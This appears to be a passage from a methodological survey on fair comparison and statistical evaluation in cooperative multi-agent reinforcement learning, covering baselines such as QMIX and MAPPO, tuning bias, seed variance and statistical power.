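A test of a centralised critic changes what the critic receives, so the policies should receive the same observations in both versions. The test is impossible in some environments, such as the simulated football game Google Research Football, where each player's observation already describes the full state of the match. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats independent PPO and MAPPO as one method there. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem in a version of multi-agent MuJoCo that Wang and colleagues modified in 2023. Every agent in that version observes the whole environment instead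 of its own part, which probably helps independent learners most, since they have no other way to get the missing information.

The policies of two centralised methods can also differ in their inputs. In Hanabi, Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with the Simplified Action Decoder, whose agents receive an extra input about the other players' past choices. MAPPO's agents lack this input but averaged 23.04 points in the five-player game, compared with 22.06 for the Simplified Action Decoder. Here the difference in information makes MAPPO's result more impressive.

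A poorly designed input can make a centralised critic look worse than it is. MAPPO did badly in StarCraft, especially on maps with many agents, when Yu and colleagues joined all the agents' observations into one long input for the critic.

Parameter sharing changes how much data each network learns from. If ten robots share one network, every simulation step gives that network ten examples instead of one. This is a large advantage when the robots do similar jobs. When their roles differ, one network has to learn several behaviours, and Papoudakis and colleagues cite earlier evidence that sharing can then become a bottleneck. A method's name often doesn't show whether its agents share networks. Lowe and colleagues gave each MADDPG agent its own networks, but many later papers share them. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for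 Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 published papers and counted both versions as MADDPG.

Methods can differ greatly in network size. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the critic of LICA, a method reported to beat QMIX, had 29.7 million weights, while QMIX's mixing network had 41,000. They cut LICA's critic to 389,000 weights for their own tests. Widening QMIX's layers from 64 to 256 units also raised its win rate by 18 percentage points on one difficult map.

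A centralised critic has more weights than a local critic with the same layer widths, because it takes in every agent's observations. If ten robots each observe 30 numbers and the critic's first layer has 64 units, that layer has 1,920 weights in a local critic and 19,200 in a centralised one. A researcher can widen the local critic until the totals match, as Iqbal and Sha roughly did across their methods, or run the local critic at both sizes to see whether the extra weights help.

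### The dispute over environment steps

Papoudakis and colleagues gave on-policy methods ten times as many environment steps as off-policy ones, because on-policy methods cannot keep reusing old experience. With a fast simulator, an on-policy method can collect many more steps in about the same time, so giving both kinds of method the same step limit would penalise on-policy methods for using data that is quick to collect. Gorsane and colleagues adopted the rule in their proposed protocol, with defaults of 20 million steps for on-policy methods and 2 million for off-policy ones. Only two of the 75 papers they reviewed had followed it.

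Results with equal steps suggest that PPO may not need such a large allowance. Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO, independent PPO and QMIX for at most 10 million steps each in SMAC, and both PPO methods did at least as well as QMIX on most maps. The number of steps mattered more when they compared MAPPO with RODE, an off-policy method that learns roles for the agents. They took RODE's results from its original paper and recorded MAPPO's results at two points in training. The table gives the median percentage of battles won on four maps:

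| Map | RODE | MAPPO at RODE's step count | MAPPO after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 89.8 | 51.6 | 90.6 |
| 3s5z | 93.8 | 71.9 | 96.9 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 71.1 | 65.6 | 89.1 |
| corridor | 65.6 | 93.8 | 100.0 |

On MMM2, RODE leads by 38 points at equal steps, and MAPPO catches up only with longer training. RODE might also have improved with more steps, so the last column doesn't show which method is better in the long run. On corridor, MAPPO leads both at equal steps and after longer training, so its advantage there doesn't depend on which rule is used.

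The argument from computing time is also weakest in SMAC, the field's most popular environment. It assumes a reasonably fast simulator, but Gorsane and colleagues describe SMAC as one of the most computationally demanding environments. Papoudakis and colleagues used five processor cores for each SMAC experiment and one for each of the others, and still gave on-policy methods 40 million steps in SMAC. A comparison based on equal computing time should time all methods on the same machine.

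Many comparisons are unaffected by the dispute. Independent PPO and MAPPO are both on-policy, and IQL and QMIX are both off-policy, so both methods in each pair can train for the same number of steps. The rule matters when a table ranks independent PPO against QMIX, or MAPPO against IQL. Giving the PPO method ten times the steps favours the independent learner in the first case and the centralised one in the second.

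Comparing methods after the same number of steps can show which learns more from the same experience, which matters for training physical robots. If the methods instead get equal computing time, the comparison can show which produces a better team in the same number of hours on the same machine. A 20-million-step run passes 2 million steps, so researchers can report scores at both points without extra training. The 2-million-step score may be unfair, though, if the method's settings change on a schedule planned for the longer run.

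Such schedules can also distort a comparison in which every method gets the same number of steps. *TANDEM* (2026), which proposes a way to balance centralised and local critics, trains every method for 1,000 episodes. Its value-based baselines reduce their random exploration over 2,000 episodes, so they still choose 52.5% of their actions at random when training ends. The tests remove this randomness, but the baselines have had little training experience close to their best behaviour. Shortening the schedule to fit the 1,000 episodes would have made the comparison fairer to them.

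Equal steps do not guarantee equal learning either. Researchers often run several copies of a simulator in parallel and update the networks after each round of episodes. Hu and colleagues write the total number of steps as

$$S = E \cdot P \cdot I$$

where $E$ is the number of steps in an episode, $P$ the number of parallel copies and $I$ the number of rounds of updates. With $S$ and $E$ fixed, a method using eight copies gets one eighth as many rounds as a method using one. In their tests with QMIX, fewer copies gave better results for the same number of steps, though training took longer and was less stable. The original settings of QPLEX, another rival of QMIX, used one copy. Hu and colleagues gave all the methods they compared on SMAC eight.

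Which method performs better can depend on when training stops. Formanek and colleagues used recorded StarCraft battles to train agents with a version of QMIX and with behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. QMIX was ahead after 25,000 training steps and behind after 50,000.

### Tuning effort and lucky winners

When a researcher tunes a method by keeping the best of several configurations, part of the winner's advantage is luck, and simple statistics give the size of this part. Suppose a researcher tries 20 configurations on 3 seeds each. All of them have the same true mean return, 50, and the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$, is 10. The average of three runs then has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{3}$, or about 5.8. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best configuration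 looks too good by

$$1.87 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.08\,\sigma$$

which is 10.8 points here. The researcher expects to see a score of about 60.8 from a configuration that is really worth 50.

Suppose the baseline is an identical method that the researcher ran only with default settings, on 3 seeds. Its expected score is 50, so it loses by 10.8 points on average. Its score is one of 21 draws from the same distribution and has a 1 in 21 chance of being the highest, so the "new" method wins about 95% of such comparisons without being any better. If the researcher reruns the winning configuration on fresh seeds and reports only those runs, its expected score drops back to 50 and each method has an even chance of winning.

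Adding seeds reduces the bias slowly, and going from 3 to 12 per configuration only halves it. Adding configurations increases the bias slowly too, with the figure of 1.87 rising to 2.16 for 40 configurations and 2.43 for 80.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, measured the effect in searches that used a large language model to rewrite the code of single-agent learning algorithms. Each search screened about 230 programs in short runs, trained the last five in full and kept the one with the highest score. They then retrained the winners for nine tasks that used PPO or a deep Q-network. The new scores were lower than the selection scores on seven tasks, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, and higher on two. Without selection bias, at least seven of nine scores would still drop about 9% of the time, so the count alone is modest evidence, though the direction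 matches the calculation. Li and colleagues reported the new scores instead of the selection scores.

Fresh seeds remove the luck but keep any real benefit from better settings, so an untuned baseline remains at a disadvantage. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) examined single-agent learning from 49 fixed datasets. They compared their own tuned models with the original programs, run with published settings or the closest available. The ranking of two algorithms, implicit Q-learning and batch-constrained Q-learning, reversed after tuning. The tuned models also used different code, which may explain part of the change.

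In single-agent control, researchers commonly split each batch of PPO's experience into 32 or 64 parts and update on each part in turn. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, solved none of their selected StarCraft maps when they split the batch into four. A researcher who copied the single-agent settings could easily conclude that PPO does not work for teams.

The most common way to match tuning effort is to give every method the same number of trials. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) sets 40 trials per task for all its algorithms, but it takes some of the tuned settings from an existing software library and runs new searches only for the proposed method, one baseline and a new group of tasks. Reusing settings saves a lot of computing, but the comparison is fair only if the library's search was as thorough and its code behaves the same way.

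A method with more settings may need more trials to reach its best. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 80 trials to methods with separately tuned upper and lower limits on policy changes, and 40 to methods without them. The proposed method therefore gets twice as many trials as ordinary MAPPO, but the same number as a version of MAPPO with separate limits, which makes that version the better baseline. Doubling the trials would add little through luck alone, about $0.12\,\sigma$ to the selection score with five seeds per trial and equally good configurations.

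A tuning search can favour one method even when every method gets the same number of trials. The search range may leave out the best settings for one of them. Omi and colleagues checked for this by testing whether the top tenth of their trials lay near the edge of the range more often than trials in general, and found almost no difference. Short trials favour configurations that learn quickly at first, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their screening may have discarded programs that start slowly and finish well. *TANDEM* scores tuning trials and final results on separate sets of randomly generated worlds, so the tuning cannot fit the worlds used in the final test.

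Even a perfectly matched tuning search shows only how good each method is at its best. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) compares its new method with a tuned variant of MAPPO on two tasks where their final returns are similar. Across five configurations with five seeds each, the new method is less sensitive to its settings and learns faster. A table of best-tuned returns would not show these differences, which matter to anyone who cannot run a long search.

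### Code details and the case of QMIX

Two programs for the same algorithm can perform very differently even with matched settings. On a task where a simulated two-legged cheetah learns to run, Li and colleagues' own version of single-agent SAC reached a return of 5,094, while CleanRL, a public implementation, reached 11,002 with the same network size and settings. Their search improved their own version by 78%, to 9,054, still below CleanRL's starting return. The same search improved CleanRL's version by only 0.6%. On the nine tasks where they started from both their own code and public code, the average gain was 35.0% for their own and 9.2% for the public code. A weak baseline can therefore make an improvement look several times larger than it would against a good one.

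Hu and colleagues found the same problem in research on QMIX. Several later methods relaxed QMIX's condition that the joint value never falls when one agent's value rises, and their authors reported higher win rates in SMAC. Hu and colleagues read the programs and found that they also differed in details unrelated to the condition. They then tested such details on QMIX itself:

- Replacing RMSProp with Adam, another rule for turning gradients into weight updates, raised the win rate on corridor by 100 points when eight simulators ran in parallel.
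- Lengthening the period over which random exploration fades, from 100,000 to 500,000 steps, added 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. With a million steps, training collapsed.
- Training towards targets that combine rewards from several steps sped up learning, as long as later steps did not get too much weight.
- A replay buffer of 5,000 episodes gave more stable training than one of 20,000, probably because old experience goes out of date quickly when teammates are learning.

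Finally, they tuned QMIX separately for each map. The next table shows their results next to the QMIX scores of Yu and colleagues, who also trained for up to 10 million steps. All figures are median win rates, in percent.

| Map | Hu and colleagues, ordinary QMIX | Hu and colleagues, tuned QMIX | Yu and colleagues, QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0 | 100 | 84.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 93 | 9.4 |
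| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 93 | 82.8 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 100 | 39.1 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 84 | 90 | 75.8 |
| MMM2 | 98 | 100 | 87.5 |

A new method that wins 80% of battles on corridor would beat one of these three versions of QMIX and lose to the other two. Part of the difference between the versions may come from how their win rates were measured, since Hu and colleagues report the best median and Yu and colleagues use the last ten evaluations of each run.

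Hu and colleagues retested the methods said to beat QMIX. They made the same code options available for all of them and chose one general configuration for each. QMIX had the highest average score on the difficult tasks, at 94.9%. The value-based methods Qatten, QPLEX and WQMIX scored 92.7%, 92.5% and 90.5%, and the policy-based methods scored between 29.2% and 84.0%. LICA, a policy-based method, may have been at a disadvantage because it was trained for 10 million steps here, compared with 64 million originally.

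The retest removes the evidence that relaxing the condition helps in SMAC, but it is weaker evidence that QMIX is best. VDN, which adds the agents' values, averaged 91.2%. Most of QMIX's lead over VDN comes from one map, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where QMIX won 75% of battles and VDN won 43%. On the other eight StarCraft maps, QMIX averaged 96.8% and VDN 96.4%. Hu and colleagues had used 3s5z_vs_3s6z to choose the configurations, and they ran VDN and WQMIX with QMIX's settings. They judged that the best settings for these methods were similar, but separate searches might have narrowed the gap.

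Published scores for the same method vary even when papers appear to use the same conditions. Gorsane and colleagues collected QMIX's results on MMM2, a SMAC map that 13 of the 75 papers they reviewed used to test QMIX or a variant of it. The SMAC version and the length of training explained some of the spread, but differences remained after they matched both and every other detail the papers mentioned. They attribute the remaining differences to unreported details of the code or the evaluation. Some may also come from random variation between runs, since most SMAC papers use only about five runs. In either case, rerunning a baseline in the same codebase as the new method is much safer than copying its score from another paper.

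### One label for several algorithms

Sometimes the baselines share only a name. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, is a single-agent algorithm for learning from recorded data, and it keeps value estimates low for actions the data do not cover. Formanek and colleagues looked at five papers on teams that learn from recorded data. All five claimed to beat a "multi-agent CQL", under labels such as MACQL, MA-CQL and CQL-MA, but they described it differently:

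- Yang and colleagues (2021) split a joint value into one part per agent.
- Pan and colleagues (2022) added CQL to MADDPG, with the Gumbel-Softmax for discrete actions.
- Meng and colleagues (2023) mentioned CQL with a "mixing network" and gave no further details.
- Shao and colleagues (2023) called theirs a naive extension of CQL and gave its loss function.
- Wang and colleagues (2023) split the joint value and also constrained the policy.

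Only Shao and colleagues released the full code for their version. To see whether the choice matters, Formanek and colleagues added CQL to QMIX and MADDPG and trained both on the same recorded battles. The MADDPG version did better on the map 8m, and the QMIX version did better on 5m_vs_6m. A paper could call either one multi-agent CQL and report a larger or smaller lead for its own method, depending on the map.

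## Why runs of the same method differ

A researcher can match the inputs, training steps, tuning and code of two methods and still find a gap between them that is due to chance. Two runs of the same method with identical code and settings often end with very different returns. We need to know how large these chance differences are before we can interpret a gap between methods.

### Sources of variation

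A training run uses random numbers for several purposes. The program sets the initial weights of the networks at random, the agents try random actions to explore, and the environment may randomise starting positions or the results of actions. Off-policy methods also draw random samples from the replay buffer. Small differences between runs can grow, because the agents' behaviour determines what data they learn from. If a warehouse robot happens to deliver a shelf early in one run, the reward makes further deliveries more likely, and those bring more rewards to learn from. In another run, the first delivery may come a million steps later.

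In principle a seed fixes all these choices. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small single-agent networks on a laptop processor, then repeated six of the runs with the same seeds and reproduced every final weight exactly. Graphics processors make this harder because they add many numbers in parallel. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, and a tiny rounding difference can eventually change an action. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists graphics processors among the sources of randomness in experiments. Some programs also leave a random-number generator unseeded. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found this in the training code of KEEP, a team of learned agents that defends a simulated computer network. Two KEEP runs with identical settings diverge from their first updates.

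Some researchers train both methods on the same list of seeds, hoping chance differences will partly cancel. This may fail if one generator supplies all the random numbers, because initialising a centralised critic's extra weights uses more of them and so changes every later draw. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore recommends considering separate generators for the agent and the environment, so that two agents with the same seed share some of the environment's randomness. The benefit can still be small. Reveron-Fonseca compared two networks on 30 shared seeds, and the gap between them had a standard deviation across seeds of about 12 percentage points, roughly what two unrelated sets of runs would give.

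How much runs differ also depends on the method and the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran several single-agent algorithms five times each on simulated robots. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, had a mean return of 2,965 on a one-legged hopping robot, with a 95% interval from 2,854 to 3,076. DDPG had a mean return of 5,037 on the two-legged cheetah, with a 95% interval from 3,664 to 6,574. Five runs gave a fairly precise estimate of the mean in the first case but a very rough one in the second.

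### Joint conventions and the climbing game

Teams have a further source of variation, because the agents adapt to one another. Two robots that meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right. Either convention works, and chance events early in training decide which one a team learns. Once the team has learned one, neither robot gains by changing alone. The choice affects the return when some conventions are better than others, which is often the case, and a team can get stuck with a poor one.

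The climbing game, one of the two matrix games in the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, shows how this happens. Two agents each choose an action, and both receive the payoff in the corresponding cell:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

Early in training, both agents act almost at random. With a random partner, agent 1 earns 3.7 on average from A, −7.7 from B and −6.3 from C, so it learns to prefer A. Agent 2 earns −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C, so it learns to prefer C. The payoff for this pair of actions is 5. Agent 2 can then raise the payoff to 6 by switching to B, after which agent 1 can raise it to 7 by switching to B too.

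The game has two equilibria, the cells with payoffs 7 and 11. A team at 7 is stuck because reaching 11 requires agent 1 to switch to C and agent 2 to A, and if only one switches, the payoff is −30. Which equilibrium a team reaches, if it reaches either, depends on how often both agents happened to try the right pair of actions together.

An episode in the benchmark repeats the game 25 times, so a team that always gets 11, 7 or 5 has a return of 275, 175 or 125, respectively. Papoudakis and colleagues published a mean and a ± figure over five seeds for each method. If we assume that each team played the same pair of actions throughout the episode, only one set of five payoffs from the matrix fits both numbers for each method below, so we can reconstruct the five separate returns.

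| Method | Published maximum return | Reconstructed returns of the five runs | Published average over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 195.00 ± 67.82 | 275, 275, 175, 125, 125 | 134.65 ± 0.63 |
| COMA | 185.00 ± 48.99 | 275, 175, 175, 175, 125 | 177.31 ± 49.52 |
| QMIX | 175.00 ± 54.77 | 275, 175, 175, 125, 125 | 125.50 ± 0.54 |
| MAPPO | 175.00 ± 0.00 | 175, 175, 175, 175, 175 | 170.76 ± 1.79 |

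Independent Q-learning (IQL) has a mean return of 195, but none of its runs returned close to that. QMIX and MAPPO have the same mean as each other, although every MAPPO team received a reward of 7 at each step and only two of the five QMIX teams did.

The maximum return is taken at the best evaluation point, one of 100 in the matrix games. Averaged over all of training (last column), the IQL runs scored about 135 and differed by less than a point, so probably none stayed at 275 for long. It seems that the teams kept moving between pairs of actions, and two teams were on a pair worth 11 at the best evaluation point. IQL has the highest maximum return of the nine methods in this game but the seventh-highest average. The COMA runs, in contrast, differed almost as much over all of training as at their best point, which fits teams that settled on different joint actions early and kept to them.

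*What Broke & Why* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning applied to already trained models, warns against mistaking the spread in one run's scores across checkpoints for the spread between separate runs. Only the spread between runs can show how many runs a researcher needs.

The ± figures need care as well. Papoudakis and colleagues label them 95% confidence intervals, but for the reconstructed runs they equal the standard deviation:

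$$\sqrt{\frac{80^2+80^2+(-20)^2+(-70)^2+(-70)^2}{5}} = 67.82$$

A standard deviation measures how far the runs lie from their mean, whereas a confidence interval shows how precisely they estimate the true mean. To get the usual interval for five runs, we divide the sum of squares by 4 instead of 5, which gives a standard deviation of 75.8, then divide by $\sqrt5$ and multiply by 2.78, the value from the $t$ distribution for five observations. This gives 195 ± 94, or roughly 101 to 289. The upper end exceeds 275, the best possible return in this game, which shows that a symmetric interval is poorly suited to returns that fall into three clusters. If the benchmark's other ± figures are also standard deviations, their $t$ intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as the published ones.

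### Runs that either succeed or fail

Returns also form clusters in single-agent tasks when some runs solve the task and others never do. One example comes from Li and colleagues' tests on MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and failing gives a return of −200. One of their evolved programs, a variant of the deep Q-network, averaged −178.6 in a first test on three seeds and −144.9 on ten seeds. Eight of the ten runs had returns between −153.9 and −120.6, and the other two failed.

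Eight runs reached the goal, with a mean of −131, and two failed. If we take 20% as the true failure rate, we can work out what a three-seed experiment would find:

| Failed runs out of three | Probability | Expected mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | −131 |
| 1 | 38% | −154 |
| 2 | 10% | −177 |
| 3 | 1% | −200 |

The first experiment had two failures, which would happen about one time in ten. A draw with no failures is five times as likely and would have made the program look completely reliable. The unmodified algorithm returned −200 on all ten seeds, so the evolved program was better in either case, but its apparent improvement rose from 11% to 27.5% with the extra seeds.

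In another of their tasks, a robot arm has to insert a peg into a hole. The original program's returns on three seeds were 25.7, 5.3 and 3,424.7, and the evolved program's were 4,607.0, 2.7 and 4,617.0. The mean rose by 167%, mostly because two runs succeeded instead of one, which is weak evidence of an improvement. For results like these, the number of successful runs and their typical return are more informative than the mean.

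### Which observations are independent

Henderson and colleagues tested how far chance can separate two averages. They trained TRPO ten times on the cheetah task with identical settings and different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's mean curve. The curves were far apart. A $t$-test, which compares the difference between two means with the variation inside the groups, gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$. Both groups used the same method, yet the p-value, taken at face value, implies that chance would produce a difference this large in fewer than two of a thousand experiments.

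The plot is good evidence that averages of five runs can differ a lot. The $p$-value is harder to interpret because Henderson and colleagues describe an "average" test across the whole of training without stating what they counted as one observation. With one score per run, a $t$ of 9.09 from two groups of five would give a $p$-value below 0.001, so the published $t$ and $p$-value do not fit a single test of that kind. The $t$ is also surprisingly large. If we drew ten scores from a normal distribution and split them into the best five and the worst five, $t$ would typically be only about 4. Perhaps the cheetah runs fell into two clusters, or the calculation used many points from each curve.

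Points on one curve are not independent observations. A run that makes a lucky discovery early tends to stay ahead, so its later points largely reflect the same luck. Treating such related points as independent is a mistake that *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* calls pseudoreplication. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 10 and a researcher evaluates each of five runs 41 times. The standard error of the mean, which measures how far the mean is likely to be from the true value, is $10/\sqrt{5}$, or about 4.5. Treating all 205 points as independent would give $10/\sqrt{205}$, or about 0.7, and make chance differences look highly significant. The safe procedure is to reduce each run to one number, such as its final return, and compare those numbers.

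The same mistake can occur within an evaluation. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's evaluation script, when run in parallel on 12 workers without a seed, visits at most 12 distinct scenarios and replays each eight or nine times. A mean over 100 such episodes looks more precise than it is. They know of no published score produced this way.

### Separating training variance from evaluation noise

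A run's measured score also contains some luck from the evaluation. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ be the variance of true performance between runs, $\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2$ the variance of the return between episodes of one trained team, and $m$ the number of evaluation episodes. If the episodes are independent, the variance of measured scores is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{m}$$

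and the variance of a mean over $n$ runs is $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2/n$. More evaluation episodes shrink only the second term, while more runs shrink both.

For a win rate, each episode counts as 1 or 0, and a team that wins half its battles has an episode variance of 0.25. Over 32 episodes, its measured win rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{32}} \approx 0.088$$

or about 9 percentage points. A team whose true win rate is 50% can therefore easily score 41% or 59%. With 100 episodes the standard error falls to 5 points.

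Suppose the true win rates of separate runs have a standard deviation of 10 points. Five runs with 32 episodes each then give a mean with a standard error of 6.0 points. Unlimited episodes per run would reduce the standard error to 4.5 points, while ten runs with 32 episodes each would reduce it to 4.2. In this example, doubling the number of runs helps more than adding any number of episodes.

To estimate the two terms separately, a researcher can save each trained network and evaluate it again. The weights are unchanged, so any difference between the two scores is evaluation noise. Reveron-Fonseca did this in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world in which an agent with a narrow field of view must find and pick up a red ball within 32 steps. Reveron-Fonseca trained a network with memory and a smaller one without, on 30 seeds each, and tested every final network once on the same 64 maps and then three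 more times. Agents with memory succeeded in 84.0% of episodes, and agents without it in 58.9%.

Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for the network with memory, 37% for the network without, and 25% for the gap between them. Most of the variation in final success therefore came from differences between the trained networks. The maps differed greatly in difficulty, but this did not distort the comparison because both networks faced the same ones. Generalizing to unseen maps would also require accounting for which maps were chosen.

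A yes-or-no summary was much less reliable. Reveron-Fonseca counted the task as "acquired" once a network reached a success rate of at least 75% in two consecutive evaluations during training. Noise made up 76% of the variance in this result, and replaying the saved checkpoints changed it for 8 of the 30 networks with memory. A small change in a score near the threshold can turn a yes into a no, so the summary still contains much of the curve's noise even though it loses most of the information.

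These percentages come from one task, one learning algorithm and small single-agent networks. In a team task where runs settle on very different conventions, evaluation noise would probably account for a smaller share of the variation, because the runs themselves differ more.

### An audit of a multi-agent benchmark

Rice and colleagues examined both kinds of variation in CAGE Challenge 4, a benchmark where a team of agents defends a simulated company network against a scripted attacker. The challenge's evaluation script seeds the network scenarios but not the agents' choice of actions, which is random for policies like KEEP's. The same trained KEEP team's mean scores differed by up to 14.9 points across repeated evaluations on the same 100 scenarios. A single mean over 100 episodes had a standard error of about 6.3 points, more than the 4.65-point gap between the top two entries on the challenge's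 leaderboard.

The noise also affected their own experiments. They had measured the benefit of a supervising rule, which sends extra repair orders to the agents, by comparing it with one evaluation of an unsupervised team called H-MARL Expert. When they evaluated that team six times against a more destructive attacker, the scores had a standard deviation of 28.2 points. The evaluation they had been using was the best of the six, 40.3 points above the average. This was ordinary luck, since the best of six draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, or 36 points here. It reduced the rule's measured gain from 455.1 points to 414.8. A lucky evaluation of the supervised team would have made the gain look larger than it was.

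All of this noise came from evaluating teams that had finished training. To measure variation from training itself, Rice and colleagues trained the released KEEP team further with three different seeds, against a moderately destructive attacker, and evaluated each resulting team three times. On average, the first team lost 52.1 points compared with the original, the second gained 69.8 and the third lost 124.2. Each team's three evaluations were consistent on whether it had improved, so the difference in direction between teams came from training. A researcher with only one of these runs could have concluded that further training helps or that it harms, depending on the seed. Against the most destructive attacker, all three teams improved on average, and evaluation noise was too large to tell whether their gains differed.

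After fixing the seeding, they also trained KEEP from scratch on three seeds. The final teams' mean scores ranged from −316.7 to −190.0. The released team scored −191.3, about as well as the best of the three, and no number of extra evaluation episodes on it would have shown that another run could end 125 points lower.

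## What a given number of seeds can detect

Runs of the same method can end with very different returns, so the averages of two methods will differ even when neither method is better. A statistical test compares the gap between the averages with the variation between runs. With three or five runs per method, as in many papers, the test is likely to detect only very large differences.

### False positives, power and effect size

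A test starts from the null hypothesis that both methods have the same true mean return. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a gap at least as large as the observed one. Researchers usually call a gap significant if p is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result when the two methods are equally good. With this threshold, it should occur in 5% of such comparisons. Power is the probability of a significant result when the methods truly differ by a given amount, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

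Power depends on the effect size, the true difference in mean return divided by the standard deviation between runs:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sigma}$$

If two methods have true means of 60 and 50 and their runs have a standard deviation of 20, then $d$ is 0.5, and a single run of the better method will beat a single run of the worse one only about 64% of the time.

Welch's t-test suits these comparisons because it doesn't assume that both methods vary equally. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs, observed means $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$, and observed standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the test statistic is

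$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}$$

The denominator is the standard error of the difference. The p-value comes from a $t$ distribution with approximately

$$\nu = \frac{\left(s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1-1}+\dfrac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2-1}}$$

degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom mean a less certain estimate of the variation, so $t$ has to be larger to count as significant.

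A simple formula gives the number of runs needed. With $n$ runs per method, the standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference must be about $1.96+0.84=2.8$ standard errors. Setting $d\sigma = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

An effect of 0.5 therefore needs about 64 runs of each method, and an effect of 1 needs about 16. For small samples, the formula underestimates the smallest detectable effect because it treats the standard deviation as known. At five runs it gives $d=1.8$, while the exact figure is 2.0. At three runs it gives 2.3, while the exact figure is 3.1.

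The next table gives the exact figures. The power columns follow *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019), which simulated 10,000 comparisons for each entry, with normally distributed returns.

| Runs per method | Smallest $d$ with 80% power | Power if $d=0.5$ | Power if $d=1$ | Power if $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 7% | 16% | 47% |
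| 5 | 2.0 | 11% | 28% | 79% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 18% | 56% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 34% | 87% | over 99% |
| 50 | 0.6 | 69% | over 99% | over 99% |

Five runs are plenty when one method learns the task and the other doesn't. In the four-robot warehouse, MAPPO's return of 49.42 and VDN's of 0.80 are dozens of standard deviations apart. Two good methods usually differ by much less. Colas and colleagues trained SAC and TD3, a refinement of DDPG, 192 times each on the simulated cheetah, and SAC led by 0.93 standard deviations. The formula gives about 19 runs per method to detect that lead, though Colas and colleagues report that 10 to 15 would be enough for their data.

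### Limits of exact tests

The t-test assumes that returns are roughly normal, and three or five runs are far too few to check this. A permutation test avoids the assumption. If the two methods are equivalent, the labels on the runs are interchangeable, so every way of dividing the runs into two groups is equally likely. The p-value is the share of divisions that produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the observed one.

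With three runs of each method, a two-sided permutation test can divide the six runs into two groups of three in only $\binom{6}{3}=20$ ways. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, swapping the two groups gives an equally large gap, so p cannot fall below $2/20$. When the two methods share seeds, the test instead uses every combination of signs for the per-seed differences, and $n$ seeds give $2^n$ combinations.

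| Runs per method | Smallest p, separate runs | Smallest p, paired seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

An exact test can therefore never reach significance at the 5% level with three runs per method or with five paired seeds. The same limits apply to exact rank tests such as the Mann–Whitney test, which had zero power in the simulations with three runs, even at $d=2$. A t-test on three runs can give a p-value below 0.05, but only because it assumes a normal distribution.

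### Significant results from weak tests

Low power also distorts the results that do pass the test. With five runs per method, $t$ must exceed 2.31, and the standard error is $\sqrt{2/5}$, or 0.63, of the standard deviation between runs. The observed gap must therefore be at least

$$2.31 \times 0.63 \approx 1.46$$

observed standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.5, a significant result thus shows a gap nearly three times as large in these units. About one significant result in thirty would also favour the wrong method.

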